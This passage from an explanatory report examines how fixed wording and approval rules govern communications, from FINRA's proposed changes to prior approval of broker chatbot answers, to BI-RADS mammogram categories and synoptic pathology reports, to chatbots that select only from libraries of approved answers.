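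A chatbot operator could use the template rule almost unchanged. A reviewer would approve the sentence "Your fund returned __% last year, after fees" once, and software would fill in the number from the firm's records. The reviewer would also need to approve the source of the number, since wrong data would make the sentence false.

### How one chatbot answer can change class

In guidance posted in May 2024, FINRA made firms as responsible for AI-generated communications as for those written by people. A chatbot's messages can fall into any of FINRA's three classes of communication, depending on their nature and how many people receive them. If the chatbot recommends an investment to a retail customer, Regulation Best Interest, the SEC's conduct standard for such recommendations, also applies.

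Suppose a brokerage's chatbot tells customers who ask about the firm's bond fund, "Our bond fund is a good choice if you can accept small losses." This answer is correspondence if 25 retail investors receive it within 30 days, but it becomes a retail communication if a 26th receives it in that period. Because it promotes the firm's product, a principal should then have approved it before the first customer saw it.

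A firm that uses stored answers can avoid this problem. It can expect a popular answer to reach more than 25 people, so a principal approves it once at the start. But if a model writes a slightly different answer for each customer, the firm could argue that every answer is separate correspondence that needs no prior approval, even if thousands of customers ask the same question. The rule doesn't specify how different two texts must be to count as separate communications.

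This would put the stricter requirement on the more predictable chatbot. FINRA could fix this by counting all of a chatbot's answers to essentially the same question as one communication. Someone would have to decide which questions are essentially the same.

### What FINRA found in the filings

In July 2026, FINRA (2026) published Regulatory Notice 26-14, which proposes changing the rule and includes figures on the required filings FINRA reviewed from 2023 to 2025.

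| Retail communications | Number filed | Noncompliant |
|---|---|---|
| Filed before use | 4,501 | 24% |
| Those from firms in their first year | 1,295 | 889 (69%) |
| Those with a fund company's own rankings or comparisons | 1,315 | 176 (13%) |
| Filed after use | 172,898 | 10% |

A principal must approve a communication before the firm files it, so internal approval failed to catch roughly 18,000 noncompliant communications in three years. "Noncompliant" includes technical faults as well as misleading claims, and FINRA doesn't report how many there were of each.

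New firms explain why the failure rate was 24% for communications filed before use but 10% for those filed after use. They account for about four-fifths of the failures among communications filed before use. Of the other 3,206 filings in that group, about 190 failed, or roughly 6%, which is below the after-use rate. A new firm's principal has the same formal authority as an established firm's, but probably much less experience of what FINRA will accept. A hospital's first chatbot reviewers would also lack experience, so someone more experienced should check their early approvals.

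FINRA counted only required filings, which come from new firms or concern particular products, mostly funds. They aren't a random sample of what brokers send, and they exclude ordinary emails and social media replies. The 593 firms in the data filed an average of 299 communications each, but the median firm filed eight, so the totals mostly reflect a small number of firms that advertise heavily. Firms may also take more care over material they know FINRA will read. The failure rate for other communications could be higher or lower than 10%.

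The figures also don't show how many bad drafts the principals stopped. A firm's staff might write 100 advertisements, 28 of them faulty, and the principal might reject 20 of the faulty ones. The firm would then use the other 80, eight of them faulty, and FINRA would find a failure rate of 10%. It would find the same rate at a firm whose staff wrote 10 faulty advertisements out of 100 and whose principal approved everything, even though the first principal caught most of the faulty drafts and the second caught none. FINRA would need the rejected drafts too to tell the two principals apart.

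FINRA's own average review time for communications filed before use fell from 40 business days in 2023 to 29 in 2024 and 17 in 2025, though a quarter of the 2025 reviews still took 22 business days or more. A new firm has to file only 10 business days before use, and the rule doesn't explicitly require it to wait for FINRA's response, so some advertisements may well be in use before FINRA finishes reviewing them.

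### How many reviewers a chatbot would need

If a reviewer spends five minutes on each answer and works eight hours without a break, the reviewer can check 96 answers a day. A chatbot that gives 10,000 answers a day would need about 104 reviewers:

$$\frac{10{,}000 \text{ answers}}{96 \text{ answers per reviewer}} \approx 104 \text{ reviewers}$$

Customers would also wait for answers, and wait longer at busy times. Few firms would pay for this, and those that tried would soon press the reviewers to go faster. If reviewers spent 30 seconds on each answer, 11 of them would be enough, but they would have little time to check anything.

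Stored answers take far less work to approve. At the same five minutes each, a principal could approve 500 answers in about 42 hours, and the chatbot could then give them to any number of customers. The firm would have to repeat some of this work whenever its products or the law changed.

The firm could instead let the model write freely and have someone read a sample afterwards. If the model writes 10,000 answers a day, one reviewer can read about 1% of them. If one answer in 10,000 contains a dangerous error, one customer a day receives such an answer on average, but the reviewer sees one only about every 100 days. Sampling is good at finding common faults, such as a missing warning about fees, but it does little for a customer who has already acted on a rare error.

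### Personal messaging apps, the main workaround

Brokers must keep records of their business communications, and a firm can't supervise messages it never receives. Many employees, including some of the supervisors responsible for enforcing the rules, still discussed business with colleagues and clients by text message or WhatsApp because it was quicker and everyone else did.

In December 2021, JPMorgan's brokerage and related businesses agreed to pay $200 million over such messages, with $125 million going to the SEC and $75 million to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives. Dozens of similar settlements followed. By early 2025, the SEC had penalized more than 100 firms a total of over $2 billion, and the CFTC had imposed over $1 billion more, largely on banks that were also paying the SEC.

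The penalties were mainly for failing to keep and supervise the messages, whatever they contained. This makes sense as enforcement, since a regulator can't examine a message that nobody kept. But the total of over $3 billion doesn't measure harm to investors, because many of the missing messages were probably harmless.

In January 2025, shortly before the change of administration, the SEC announced settlements with another twelve firms for about $63 million. The industry has since pressed the agency's new leadership for looser rules. In October 2025, SIFMA, the main trade association for securities firms, sent the SEC a letter, *Modernizing Communications and Record Retention Rules*, asking it to change what firms must keep. According to *SIFMA Calls on SEC to Amend Communications and Record Retention Rules*, the association wants firms to be able to fit recordkeeping to their business and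 wants a uniform retention period of three years.

SIFMA later surveyed its members to support the request. According to *SIFMA Urges SEC to Overhaul Communications Retention Rules*, large firms kept as many as 28 million communications on a single weekday. The article puts the annual total at over a trillion, but 28 million a day over about 260 weekdays is about 7 billion. The survey also found that 44% of the firms had not permanently deleted messages that their own policies classed as non-essential because they feared enforcement, which is much the same reason lawyers keep adding generic risk factors to annual reports.

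Chatbots make record-keeping easier because their operators can save every conversation. Records are more likely to be missing when employees find the approved chatbot unhelpful. A broker might put a client's question to a general chatbot on a personal phone and then text the client the answer, while the firm's own logs would still look complete. Heavy fines might discourage this, and an approved chatbot that answered the question would too.

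### The proposal to end mandatory approval

Regulatory Notice 26-14 proposes to drop the requirement that a principal approve every retail communication that isn't exempt. Each firm would write its own procedures for deciding which categories need approval before use. A firm that didn't review everything in advance would have to train its staff, monitor what they sent and keep evidence that the procedures were working. The content standards would stay the same, and research reports for retail investors would still need prior approval.

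The firm would base its decisions on eight factors:

- how complex the product is, and how well the firm or employee knows it
- the qualifications of whoever prepared or endorsed the communication
- whether it recommends an investment or promotes the firm's products
- whether it promotes something offered by an affiliate or another company
- whether it appears tailored to a particular audience or person
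- whether it includes performance figures, rankings or comparisons
- the medium and how the firm distributes it
- any history of problems with the firm's or employee's communications

The list isn't exhaustive, and FINRA doesn't weight the factors. For example, a chatbot will nearly always tailor its answer to a person, but the notice doesn't specify how much extra review this calls for. Two firms could classify the same chatbot differently and both have reasonable procedures.

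FINRA gives two main reasons for the change. The first is that static social media posts, which need prior approval, have become hard to distinguish from interactive ones, which don't. A post that only its author can edit may count as interactive if other people can comment on it. The proposal would therefore abolish the distinction. The second reason is that firms using AI have trouble working out which standard applies to a communication, and the speed and volume of the output make the problem worse. FINRA would also allow firms to use AI tools to help review communications, provided that they vet, test and monitor the tools.

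The arithmetic supports FINRA on volume, since reviewing a chatbot's answers would take 104 principals, more than any firm will hire for the job. But the filing data provide little evidence that the new approach would protect investors as well as the old one, because FINRA never sees most of the affected communications. FINRA acknowledges that oversight of some communications may decrease, but it doesn't expect a material loss of protection.

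Brokers already supervise their institutional communications under a very similar standard, so FINRA could sample those and publish the failure rate. This would be better evidence than the notice contains, although the comparison would be imperfect because institutions are more sophisticated customers and firms may write to them differently.

FINRA's reasoning about advertisements with fund rankings is also questionable. It proposes to let firms file them after use, partly because their 13% failure rate is low compared with 24% for everything filed before use. But new firms inflate the 24%. The advertisements with rankings did slightly worse than the category they would join, fund advertisements filed after use, which failed about 10% of the time.

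FINRA would tighten one rule by starting a new firm's year of advance filing at its first filing, rather than when it becomes a member, as happens now. On average, these firms didn't file anything until 111 business days after joining, and more than half of the 339 firms that joined during the three years filed nothing at all under this requirement. The change is sensible because 69% of first-year filings failed.

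### What the industry and investor advocates want

Industry commenters have told FINRA that requiring a principal's approval doesn't fit with extensive use of AI to review communications. ICFDT (2026), a body that certifies derivatives professionals, supports the proposal in its comment letter. It argues that the old rule suited firms that produced a countable number of separate pieces. It also argues that treating every piece alike gives routine market commentary as much attention as a pitch for a complex product.

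ICFDT objects to the factor on qualifications, however, because a supervisor can't easily verify an outside promoter's claims of expertise. It predicts that firms will copy the factor into their manuals and then ignore it. With AI-generated text, firms might apply the factor to "whoever pressed the button". ICFDT wants FINRA to look at the person who validated the output instead, and to have firms record that person's name. It also wants firms to give more weight to credentials that an independent body can confirm and withdraw. ICFDT acknowledges that it sells such credentials, but naming the person who validated the output is a good idea with or without them.

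The change could also make compliance less certain. Connors, Leon and colleagues (2026), in *FINRA Seeks to Modernize Rule 2210*, point out that firms could no longer meet the requirement just by getting a principal's approval. They would need a reasonable system of supervision, and FINRA could later decide that theirs wasn't reasonable. A cautious firm might keep requiring a principal's approval for everything, which the proposal would allow.

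Investor advocates wrote letters raising concerns about related changes. NASAA (2025), the association of state securities regulators, responded to an earlier FINRA review by asking for narrow changes that put investor protection first. PIABA, whose members are lawyers for investors, opposed a separate amendment to Rule 2210 that would let brokers show customers projected returns, arguing that such projections are inherently misleading in most circumstances.

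PIABA's objection is also relevant to chatbots, because customers will surely ask how much an investment will earn. Prior approval lets a principal remove a promise of 12% a year before anyone relies on it. Under the new proposal, a firm could decide to check such answers only after customers receive them, although performance figures are one of the eight factors and the firm would have to defend its decision to FINRA.

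The SEC approved the projections amendment in October 2026. *Hybrid RIAs to get a head start on FINRA performance projections rule* (Almazora, 2026) reports that firms must adopt policies to ensure that a projection is relevant to its audience, explain the assumptions and risks, and keep records of its source. FINRA expects firms to show projections only to investors with the resources and expertise to evaluate them, so a chatbot open to the public generally couldn't offer them.

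### Where the proposal stands

The comment period for Notice 26-14 closed on September 11, 2026. FINRA can still revise the proposal, and the SEC has to approve any final version before it takes effect.

Judging by the projections amendment, this could take a while. FINRA first raised the idea in 2017 and proposed a narrower version in 2023. SEC staff approved that version in July 2024, but the commission suspended the approval within days. FINRA filed again in February 2026, and the SEC took eight months to approve it. In the meantime, a principal has to approve a brokerage chatbot's stored promotional answers before more than 25 retail investors receive them.

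## Clinical reports with required fields and fixed categories

In the United States, federal law requires a mammogram report to include one phrase from a closed vocabulary, a fixed list of nine phrases such as "Benign" and "Suspicious". The radiologist chooses the phrase and can send the report without a supervisor's approval. That choice largely determines what happens to the patient next, and later tests usually show whether it was right.

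Pathologists, who examine tissue under a microscope, use a looser system for reporting cancers. They fill in a list of required items but can add as much free text as they like. In most of radiology, structured reports are optional, and many doctors avoid them.

### How a mammogram gets its category

The American College of Radiology, a professional society, writes the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS). BI-RADS defines terms for what a radiologist sees, such as the shape and edges of a lump. It also defines seven assessments, numbered 0 to 6, each with a recommended next step.

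| BI-RADS number | Phrase in US law | Usual next step | Chance of cancer, as BI-RADS defines it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | "Incomplete: Need additional imaging evaluation" or "Incomplete: Need prior mammograms for comparison" | Take more images or find the old ones | Not yet assessed |
| 1 | "Negative" | Routine screening | Essentially none |
| 2 | "Benign" | Routine screening | Essentially none |
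| 3 | "Probably Benign" | Another mammogram in six months | Up to 2% |
| 4 | "Suspicious" | Biopsy | Above 2% but below 95% |
| 5 | "Highly Suggestive of Malignancy" | Biopsy | At least 95% |
| 6 | "Known Biopsy-Proven Malignancy" | Treatment | Already confirmed |

The ninth phrase, "Post-Procedure Mammogram for Marker Placement", has no BI-RADS number. Radiologists use it for images that confirm the position of a tiny marker left in the breast, usually after a biopsy.

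FDA requires the phrases under the Mammography Quality Standards Act of 1992 (MQSA). In ACR's *FDA Responses to Questions*, the agency says a BI-RADS number alone doesn't satisfy the law. But FDA doesn't decide which findings count as benign or suspicious, according to Imaging Technology News (2018). Radiologists take those definitions from ACR. The law therefore requires a recognizable conclusion in each report but leaves the medical judgment to the radiologist.

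*Enhancing Bidirectional Encoder Representations From Transformers (BERT) With Frame Semantics* (Reichenpfader, 2025) includes an invented German radiology report. It describes a round, well-defined lump in the left breast, recommends follow-up and ends with "BI-RADS 3 on the left". Any breast specialist would understand this, but the report would fail a US inspection because it lacks the words "Probably Benign".

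The phrase also determines how soon the clinic must send the results. Under the regulation in eCFR, the clinic normally has 30 days after the mammogram, but only seven days from the final interpretation if the assessment is "Suspicious" or "Highly Suggestive of Malignancy". A free-text remark such as "somewhat worrying" couldn't reliably trigger the seven-day deadline, because staff would have to guess how worried the radiologist was.

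### Twelve years between editions

The newest edition, BI-RADS v2025, came out on December 1, 2025, and the previous one in 2013. ACR (2025) says its BI-RADS committee spent several years on the new manual.

Some of the changes reverse earlier ones. The 2013 edition dropped "lobular" as a description of a lump's shape because radiologists confused it with "microlobulated", which describes an edge. The new edition brings the shape back as "lobulated" and drops "microlobulated" from mammography (ACR, 2025), but keeps "microlobulated" for ultrasound (Minichetti, Cereser and colleagues, *BI-RADS v2025*, 2026). A lump that never changed could be "lobular" in a 2010 report, "oval" in 2020 and "lobulated" in 2026. Anyone who compares old reports, or uses them to train a model, needs to know which edition each radiologist followed.

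The seven assessments have changed much less, but the action attached to one of them had become outdated. The 2013 edition recommended surgery, when appropriate, for a cancer confirmed by biopsy. The new edition recommends follow-up with a surgeon or oncologist and allows treatments other than surgery.

Twelve years is too long to wait for a correction. The ACR has made BI-RADS a digital resource, which should allow smaller and faster updates, according to AuntMinnie's *Women's Imaging MinnieCast, Episode 6*. A chatbot's software should store the version number of its categories with every answer.

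### Checklists for cancer specimens

A pathologist who describes a tumor in ordinary sentences can easily leave something out. *Exploring the interpersonal-, organization-, and system-level factors that influence the implementation* describes a synoptic report as a structured report containing only the items that matter for understanding the disease and treating the patient. For colon cancer, one line gives the number of lymph nodes the pathologist examined and another gives the number that contained cancer. Without the second number, an oncologist may not be able to decide whether the patient needs chemotherapy.

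In the United States, the College of American Pathologists (CAP) publishes a protocol for each major type of cancer. Its panels of pathologists and other cancer specialists decide which items are required and revise the protocols when staging rules or evidence change. Many items have a list of possible answers, which often includes "other" and "cannot be determined", with space for an explanation.

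Synoptic reports are more complete than narrative ones. *Synoptic reporting increases quality of upper gastrointestinal cancer pathology reports* examined Dutch reports on cancers of the esophagus and stomach from 2012 to 2016. Of the 1,148 narrative reports, 56.4% were complete, compared with 97.0% of the 1,311 synoptic reports. Sluijter, van Lonkhuijzen and colleagues (2016) reviewed 33 studies in *The effects of implementing synoptic pathology reporting in cancer diagnosis* and also found that completeness improved in all but one.

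A low score for narrative reports doesn't mean that pathologists are careless. Suppose a complete report needs 21 items, and a pathologist remembers each one 97.3% of the time, independently of the others. The share of complete reports would be only

$$0.973^{21} \approx 56\%.$$

People are bad at remembering 21 things every time, and a checklist solves exactly this problem.

The evidence that patients benefit is weaker. The Dutch researchers studied existing reports rather than assigning pathologists to a format at random, so the more careful pathologists may have preferred the synoptic form. A complete report can also be wrong, since a pathologist who is required to state whether cancer reaches the margin (the edge of the removed tissue) can still answer incorrectly.

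### Weaker evidence in radiology

A pathologist filling in a cancer protocol already knows that the patient has cancer. A radiologist often starts without a diagnosis, so it is harder to decide in advance which items a radiology report should contain.

*Cohort Study of Structured Reporting Compared with Conventional Dictation* (Johnson et al., 2009) describes one of the few controlled tests of structured reporting. Trainee radiologists dictated reports on brain MRI scans of patients with suspected stroke. Four months later, one group reported the scans again using structured software, while the other dictated as before. The structured group's average completeness score fell from 68.7 to 54.3, and its accuracy score fell from 91.5 to 88.7. The dictating group did not decline in this way. Trainees complained that the software was slow and constraining.

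The study tested only trainees with one early program, so experienced radiologists with better software might do well. But the research that favors structured reports isn't strong either. Nobel, van Geel and Robben (2022) systematically reviewed 63 studies and rated only one at the highest level of evidence. *Large language models for structured reporting in radiology* (Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025), a review mainly about models that fill in templates, cites studies in which structured reports contained fewer errors and followed national guidelines more closely. It also cites critics who find the format too rigid for nuanced interpretations.

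Radiologists can still disagree when they use fixed categories. Berg and colleagues (2000) asked five experienced radiologists, who had no specific training in BI-RADS, to assess mammograms. When the researchers grouped the assessments by whether they called for prompt action, such as a biopsy, all five radiologists agreed on only 47 of 86 lesions (55%). More than a quarter of the cases were cancers, far more than in ordinary screening, so the set was probably harder to assess than a normal day's cases.

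BI-RADS at least makes such disagreements easy to find. If one radiologist chooses category 3 and another chooses category 4, the first is recommending a six-month wait and the second a biopsy. Had they instead written "some irregularity, likely of no concern" and "mildly irregular, attention advised", a reader couldn't be sure that they disagreed.

### "Normal" findings that nobody checked

Many templates start with normal findings already filled in, and the doctor changes whatever is abnormal. This saves typing, but a doctor who overlooks a line can report a normal gallbladder in a patient whose gallbladder has been removed.

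Prefilled text may not cause more mistakes overall. Hawkins and colleagues (2012) had radiologists work for one week with prefilled reports and one week without them, then checked 1,173 reports for errors. Errors per report and median dictation time didn't differ between the weeks, though the radiologists strongly preferred the prefilled reports. The researchers counted all kinds of errors, and grammatical ones were the most common, so the average could hide a change in the rarer and more dangerous ones.

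The evidence from emergency medicine is more worrying. Berdahl and colleagues (2019) had observers follow nine trainee doctors through 180 patient visits and compared what the doctors did with what they recorded. The observers could confirm only 53% of the physical examinations in the notes, counted by body system, and audio recordings confirmed 38.5% of the questions about symptoms. Software that fills in text automatically is one plausible cause, but the study couldn't measure how much it contributed. US payment rules at the time also rewarded longer notes.

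An empty field is safer than a default answer because a reader can see that something is missing, whereas a default "normal" looks the same as a real observation. If a chatbot passes a patient's question to a pharmacist without having asked about blood thinners, its summary should contain "not asked" in that field rather than "none".

### Notes that contradict the coded answer

Doctors can also use a free-text box to record what the menu doesn't allow. Many people take different doses of warfarin on different days. A doctor whose software has no option for this might select "5 mg daily" and type "2.5 mg on Tuesdays and Thursdays" in the notes. If the pharmacist misses the note, the label will show too high a dose for those two days, and the patient could bleed.

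Palchuk and colleagues (2010), in *An unintended consequence of electronic prescriptions*, reviewed 2,914 electronic prescriptions that included free text. In 16.1% of them, the text contradicted the structured fields. The reviewers judged that 83.8% of these contradictions could have harmed the patient and 16.8% could have led to a hospital admission or death, but they didn't count actual injuries. The rate of contradictions among all prescriptions would be lower, since many have no free text.

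Better menus would solve only part of the problem. Dhavle and colleagues (2016) examined 26,341 notes on prescriptions sent to US pharmacies. About two-thirds of the notes contained information that belonged in an existing structured field, and about a fifth of those conflicted with the instructions in the directions field. Doctors may have used the notes box because it was quicker or because their software hid the right field.

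The recommendation in a mammogram report can also conflict with the assessment. Taplin and colleagues (2002) found such mismatches particularly for "Probably Benign" assessments, where the radiologist often recommended something other than the expected early repeat mammogram.

The free-text box is worth keeping because the notes show which entries the menu lacks. The software should instead compare the note with the coded answer and block sending until someone has resolved any conflict. A chatbot that displays a fixed category with an explanation underneath needs the same check, because the category "Known interaction: contact your prescriber" does little good if the explanation tells the patient that an occasional ibuprofen is fine.

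### Checking categories against what happened

BI-RADS has an advantage over most medical vocabularies, which is that doctors usually learn within a year or two whether the patient had cancer. US law takes advantage of this. At least once a year, each clinic must calculate three figures for the clinic as a whole and for each radiologist:

- the positive predictive value, which is the percentage of patients with positive mammograms who receive a cancer diagnosis within a year
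- the cancer detection rate, which is the number of cancers found through screening per 1,000 patients
- the recall rate, which is the percentage of screening mammograms that the radiologist marks as needing more images

Suppose two radiologists each read 2,000 screening mammograms and find ten cancers. One recalls 200 women and the other 400. Both have a detection rate of 5 per 1,000, but the second worried twice as many women without finding more cancers. Ten cancers are too few to draw conclusions from, so the clinic should look at several years of results. With free-text reports, someone would have to decide what each radiologist had meant before anyone could compare the two.

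Researchers can test the definitions in the same way. BI-RADS divides "Suspicious" into 4A, 4B and 4C, and a 4A finding should have a cancer risk above 2% and no higher than 10%. Minichetti and colleagues collected studies of breast MRI in which the actual cancer rates for 4A ranged from 2.5% to 14.2%. They call the results consistent with the thresholds, but 14.2% is above the 10% limit. The rates for the other two grades fell within their thresholds, at 21.4% to 41.2% for 4B and 77.2% to 83.3% for 4C.

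Breast density ratings, by contrast, cannot be checked by biopsy, and they vary widely among radiologists. The law requires radiologists to choose one of four descriptions of density, and the choice determines which of two paragraphs, with exact wording set by FDA, the patient receives. One includes "Your breast tissue is dense" and the other "Your breast tissue is not dense". Sprague and colleagues (2016) studied 83 radiologists and found that the share of mammograms they rated as dense ranged from 6.3% to 84.5%. When different radiologists read a woman's consecutive mammograms, 17.2% of women changed from dense to not dense or the reverse. The paragraph a woman receives therefore depends partly on who read her mammogram.

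A drug-interaction chatbot would be somewhere in between. "Contact your prescriber" is a clear action, but the operator won't normally find out whether the patient called or had a bleed. To audit its categories, the operator would have to arrange follow-up in advance, for example by asking a sample of patients a week later or working with a health system that can see their records.

### "Probably benign" and the temptation to wait

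A radiologist can classify a mammogram finding as "Probably Benign" if it has at most a 2% chance of being cancer. The radiologist can then repeat the mammogram in six months to see whether anything has changed, which spares many women a biopsy. In an early test, Sickles (1991) followed 3,184 such findings, and 17 (0.5%) turned out to be cancer.

The rate is higher in ordinary practice. Berg and colleagues (2020) used a national database to study 43,628 women who agreed to follow-up after a "Probably Benign" assessment. Of these, 810 (1.9%) had cancer, just inside the limit. Doctors diagnosed more than half of these cancers by the six-month visit, so the early repeat mammogram is worthwhile. But only about 72% of the women still under follow-up had that mammogram.

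Radiologists can also use the "Probably Benign" category to hide doubt. A radiologist who is unsure about a screening mammogram should normally ask for more images, which counts toward the recall rate. Choosing "Probably Benign" straight away keeps the recall rate low, and the federal detection rate doesn't count the category either. Clinics must review earlier mammograms when they learn that a patient has developed cancer, so a bad decision may still be discovered, possibly years later.

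BI-RADS v2025 closes much of this gap by adding the outcomes of "Probably Benign" assessments to its basic audit. The same problem would arise with a chatbot if its operator measured only how often it sent patients to a doctor. The easiest way to improve that number is to move doubtful cases into a milder category, so the operator should audit the mild categories at least as closely as the serious ones.

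### Law, accreditation and custom

FDA inspectors generally visit each mammography clinic once a year. According to FDA's *The Annual MQSA Inspection*, they select at least five reports and check that each has an acceptable assessment phrase and density description. This check takes little time and doesn't require skill in reading mammograms.

Such a small sample finds bad habits but misses occasional slips. If a clinic leaves the phrase out of half its reports, five random reports will include at least one faulty one about 97% of the time. If it leaves the phrase out of 10% of them, the chance falls to

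$$1 - 0.9^5 \approx 41\%.$$

According to Mourad's article for FDA, even one report without an assessment category in the sample of five brings a Level 2 violation, one grade below the most serious. The threat seems to have worked. In fiscal year 2000, clinics with this fault made up 33% of all clinics whose worst violation was Level 2. By 2002 their share had fallen to 20%, and their number had fallen too. Compliance with the mammography rules as a whole had also improved quickly in the 1990s, with the share of inspected clinics that had no violations rising from 32% in 1995 to 60% in the third year of inspections, according to Clinica's *High level of mammography facility compliance in US*.

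A change in the rules can undo some of this progress. In FDA's *2023 Scorecard Statistics* (2023), 9.1% of inspections had a Level 2 violation as their worst result. New requirements, including the density descriptions, took effect on September 10, 2024. The figure was 21.2% in FDA's *2024 Scorecard Statistics* (2024) and 22.1% in its *MQSA National Statistics* (2025). The agency doesn't break the figures down by cause, and inspectors also check equipment and staff qualifications, but the timing suggests that many clinics had trouble with the new rules.

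FDA can also bar a clinic from performing mammograms by ending its certificate. In December 2025 ACR revoked the accreditation of the Mammography Center of Monterey, in California, after an inspection found that the center hadn't sent some patients and doctors their results within 30 days. FDA then ended the center's certificate.

Pathology protocols depend mainly on accreditation. The Commission on Cancer, which accredits US cancer programs, began requiring the essential items in 2004. Idowu and colleagues (2010) later checked 2,125 cancer reports from 86 institutions and found that only about 69% contained everything required. The commission now expects 90% of eligible reports to follow CAP's synoptic format. One obstacle is that hospitals have to set up and maintain the databases behind many synoptic systems, as Schaad, Berezowska and colleagues (2023) point out in *Impact of template-based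 synoptic reporting on completeness of surgical pathology reports*.

Professional custom has done the least to establish structured radiology reporting as a whole. According to Busch and colleagues, the European Society of Radiology called in 2018 for international cooperation to spread it. The society's later update found that routine use was still lacking and asked policymakers to provide incentives.

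Law has the best record of the three, partly because radiologists were already using BI-RADS widely when FDA's final rules took effect in 1999. The agency mostly had to get the remaining clinics to comply. FDA also required very little, since a radiologist can write the whole report in free text as long as it includes the required phrases. A law that dictated every line of a brain MRI report would probably meet far more resistance. A regulator of medical chatbots could similarly require one standard phrase about urgency in each answer without regulating the rest.

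### When a finding fits no category

FDA has repeatedly had to correct even a set of nine phrases for a single kind of X-ray. It does this through "alternative standards", which let clinics depart from the regulation in specified ways.

In 2003 the list of categories had no suitable entry for a mammogram that only confirmed the position of a biopsy marker. The radiologist would have had to call the image "Benign" or "Suspicious", although it wasn't taken to determine either. FDA approved a new category that September in its *MQSA Alternative Standard #12*, but didn't write it into the regulation until 2023. By then the category had long been in common use, according to ACR's *Mammography FAQ*.

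The 2023 revision introduced a new gap. A radiologist who needed a patient's old mammograms could choose "Incomplete: Need prior mammograms for comparison" but then had to issue a final assessment within 30 days. The rule didn't allow for cases where the old images arrive and the radiologist still can't decide without taking new ones. ACR (2024) explains that radiologists would have had to give a diagnostic assessment based on a screening mammogram, in effect guessing. FDA's *MQSA Alternative Standard #25* fixed the problem on October 29, 2024, seven weeks after the rule took effect.

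Another fault was grammatical. Three of the four density descriptions began with "The breasts are", and clinics had to copy them word for word, even for patients who had only one breast or only one examined. FDA did not permit "The breast is" until July 2025, in *MQSA Alternative Standard #26*. The old wording probably didn't endanger anyone, but a woman who had lost a breast to cancer could reasonably have found it careless.

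"Incomplete" is the best-designed category on the list because it lets a radiologist hold off on a final assessment while keeping the case open. The radiologist must explain why a final assessment isn't possible, and any request for old mammograms has a deadline that applies even if they never arrive. Minichetti and colleagues add that radiologists shouldn't use "Incomplete" for a finding that already looks suspicious, since that would only delay the biopsy.

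A chatbot with fixed categories needs a similar entry, such as "None of these fits. A pharmacist will reply today", with an emergency number for anyone who is already bleeding. The software should record the patient's question and why no category applied. If many patients get this entry for the same reason, such as taking a drug missing from the list, the chatbot's owner should add a category for it within days.

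## Models that only select approved answers

The strictest way to control a chatbot's wording is to allow it only to choose from a response library of answers that experts have written and approved. The chatbot then can't invent facts, but it can still choose the wrong answer.

### How the software chooses

A typical system works in five steps:

1. Experts write an answer to each question they expect, list several ways of asking it, and have a responsible person approve the answer.
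2. A language model turns each stored question into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Questions with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. When a user asks something, the same model turns that question into a vector too.
4. Software scores the user's vector against every stored one and finds the best match.
5. If the best score is above a set threshold, the user gets the stored answer word for word. Otherwise the chatbot refers the user to a person.

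A common score is cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. For a user's question $q$ and a stored question $s$, it is

$$\text{similarity}(q,s)=\frac{q\cdot s}{\|q\|\,\|s\|}$$

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The bottom line divides this sum by the lengths of the vectors, so only their direction affects the score. Two vectors that point the same way score 1.

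Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose a user's question has the vector (3, 4). A stored question about warfarin and ibuprofen has (4, 3), and one about traveling with warfarin has (5, 0). The first scores 24/25, or 0.96, and the second 15/25, or 0.6. With a threshold of 0.9, the user gets the answer about ibuprofen. If the library had only the travel question, the system would refer the user to a pharmacist.

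A high score means that two questions resemble each other, but they may still need different answers. "Can I take ibuprofen with warfarin?" and "Can I take acetaminophen with warfarin?" differ by one word and would probably score high, but a pharmacist would answer them differently. If the library has an entry for only one of the two drugs, people who ask about the other may well get that entry.

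### Eighty wrong answers in approved words

Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot one question each, and its library of approved answers covers 800 of the questions. The software matches 95% of those correctly, so 760 people get the right answer and 40 get an answer to a different question. Of the 200 people whose questions aren't covered, the software refers 160 to a person. The other 40 ask questions similar enough to a stored one to pass the matching threshold, so they also get an answer to a different question.

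This results in 80 wrong answers made entirely of approved wording, so an output check that compared each answer with the library would pass all of them.

Raising the threshold reduces the errors but sends more people to a pharmacist. The second column below uses invented figures for a stricter setting.

| | Original threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 760 | 680 |
| Wrong answers to covered questions | 40 | 15 |
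| Wrong answers to uncovered questions | 40 | 10 |
| Referrals | 160 | 295 |
| Pharmacist's time, at five minutes per referral | 13 hours | 25 hours |

The stricter setting adds 135 referrals. It prevents 55 wrong answers, but the other 80 people would have received the right answer without waiting.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on how bad a wrong answer is. If the operator considers a wrong answer 20 times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the chatbot should answer only when the match is at least 95% likely to be right. A similarity score of 0.95 doesn't mean the match is 95% likely to be right, so the operator has to test the software on questions with known answers to find out how often matches with each score are right.

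One threshold for the whole library is also too crude. An answer that tells someone to get emergency help can have a low threshold, because showing it unnecessarily does limited harm. An answer that tells someone a drug is safe needs a much higher one.

### Vira, a chatbot that could not write

Johns Hopkins University and IBM launched Vira, a chatbot for questions about COVID-19 vaccines, in July 2021. On its website, Johns Hopkins says Vira can only look up messages approved by the university's vaccine scientists and "cannot write a new response". Johns Hopkins also publishes the full list of questions and answers.

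*Benchmark Data and Evaluation Framework for Intent Discovery Around COVID-19 Vaccine Hesitancy* (Gretz, Toledo and colleagues, 2022) describes how Vira chose its answers. By then Vira recognized 181 concerns, such as "Is the vaccine safe?" It used a classifier, a model trained to sort messages into fixed groups, instead of comparing vectors. Most of the 7,990 examples used to train and test the classifier came from people the team paid to phrase each concern in several ways.

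The classifier gave each concern a confidence score, and the team set the threshold at 0.296, the lowest value at which more than 85% of the answers in a trial set were right. In the final test, precision was 0.88, meaning 88% of the answers Vira gave matched the question. Recall was 0.77, meaning 77% of all the questions got the right answer. At those rates, out of 100 questions that the library covered, Vira would answer 77 correctly and about 10 wrongly, and would give no answer to about 13.

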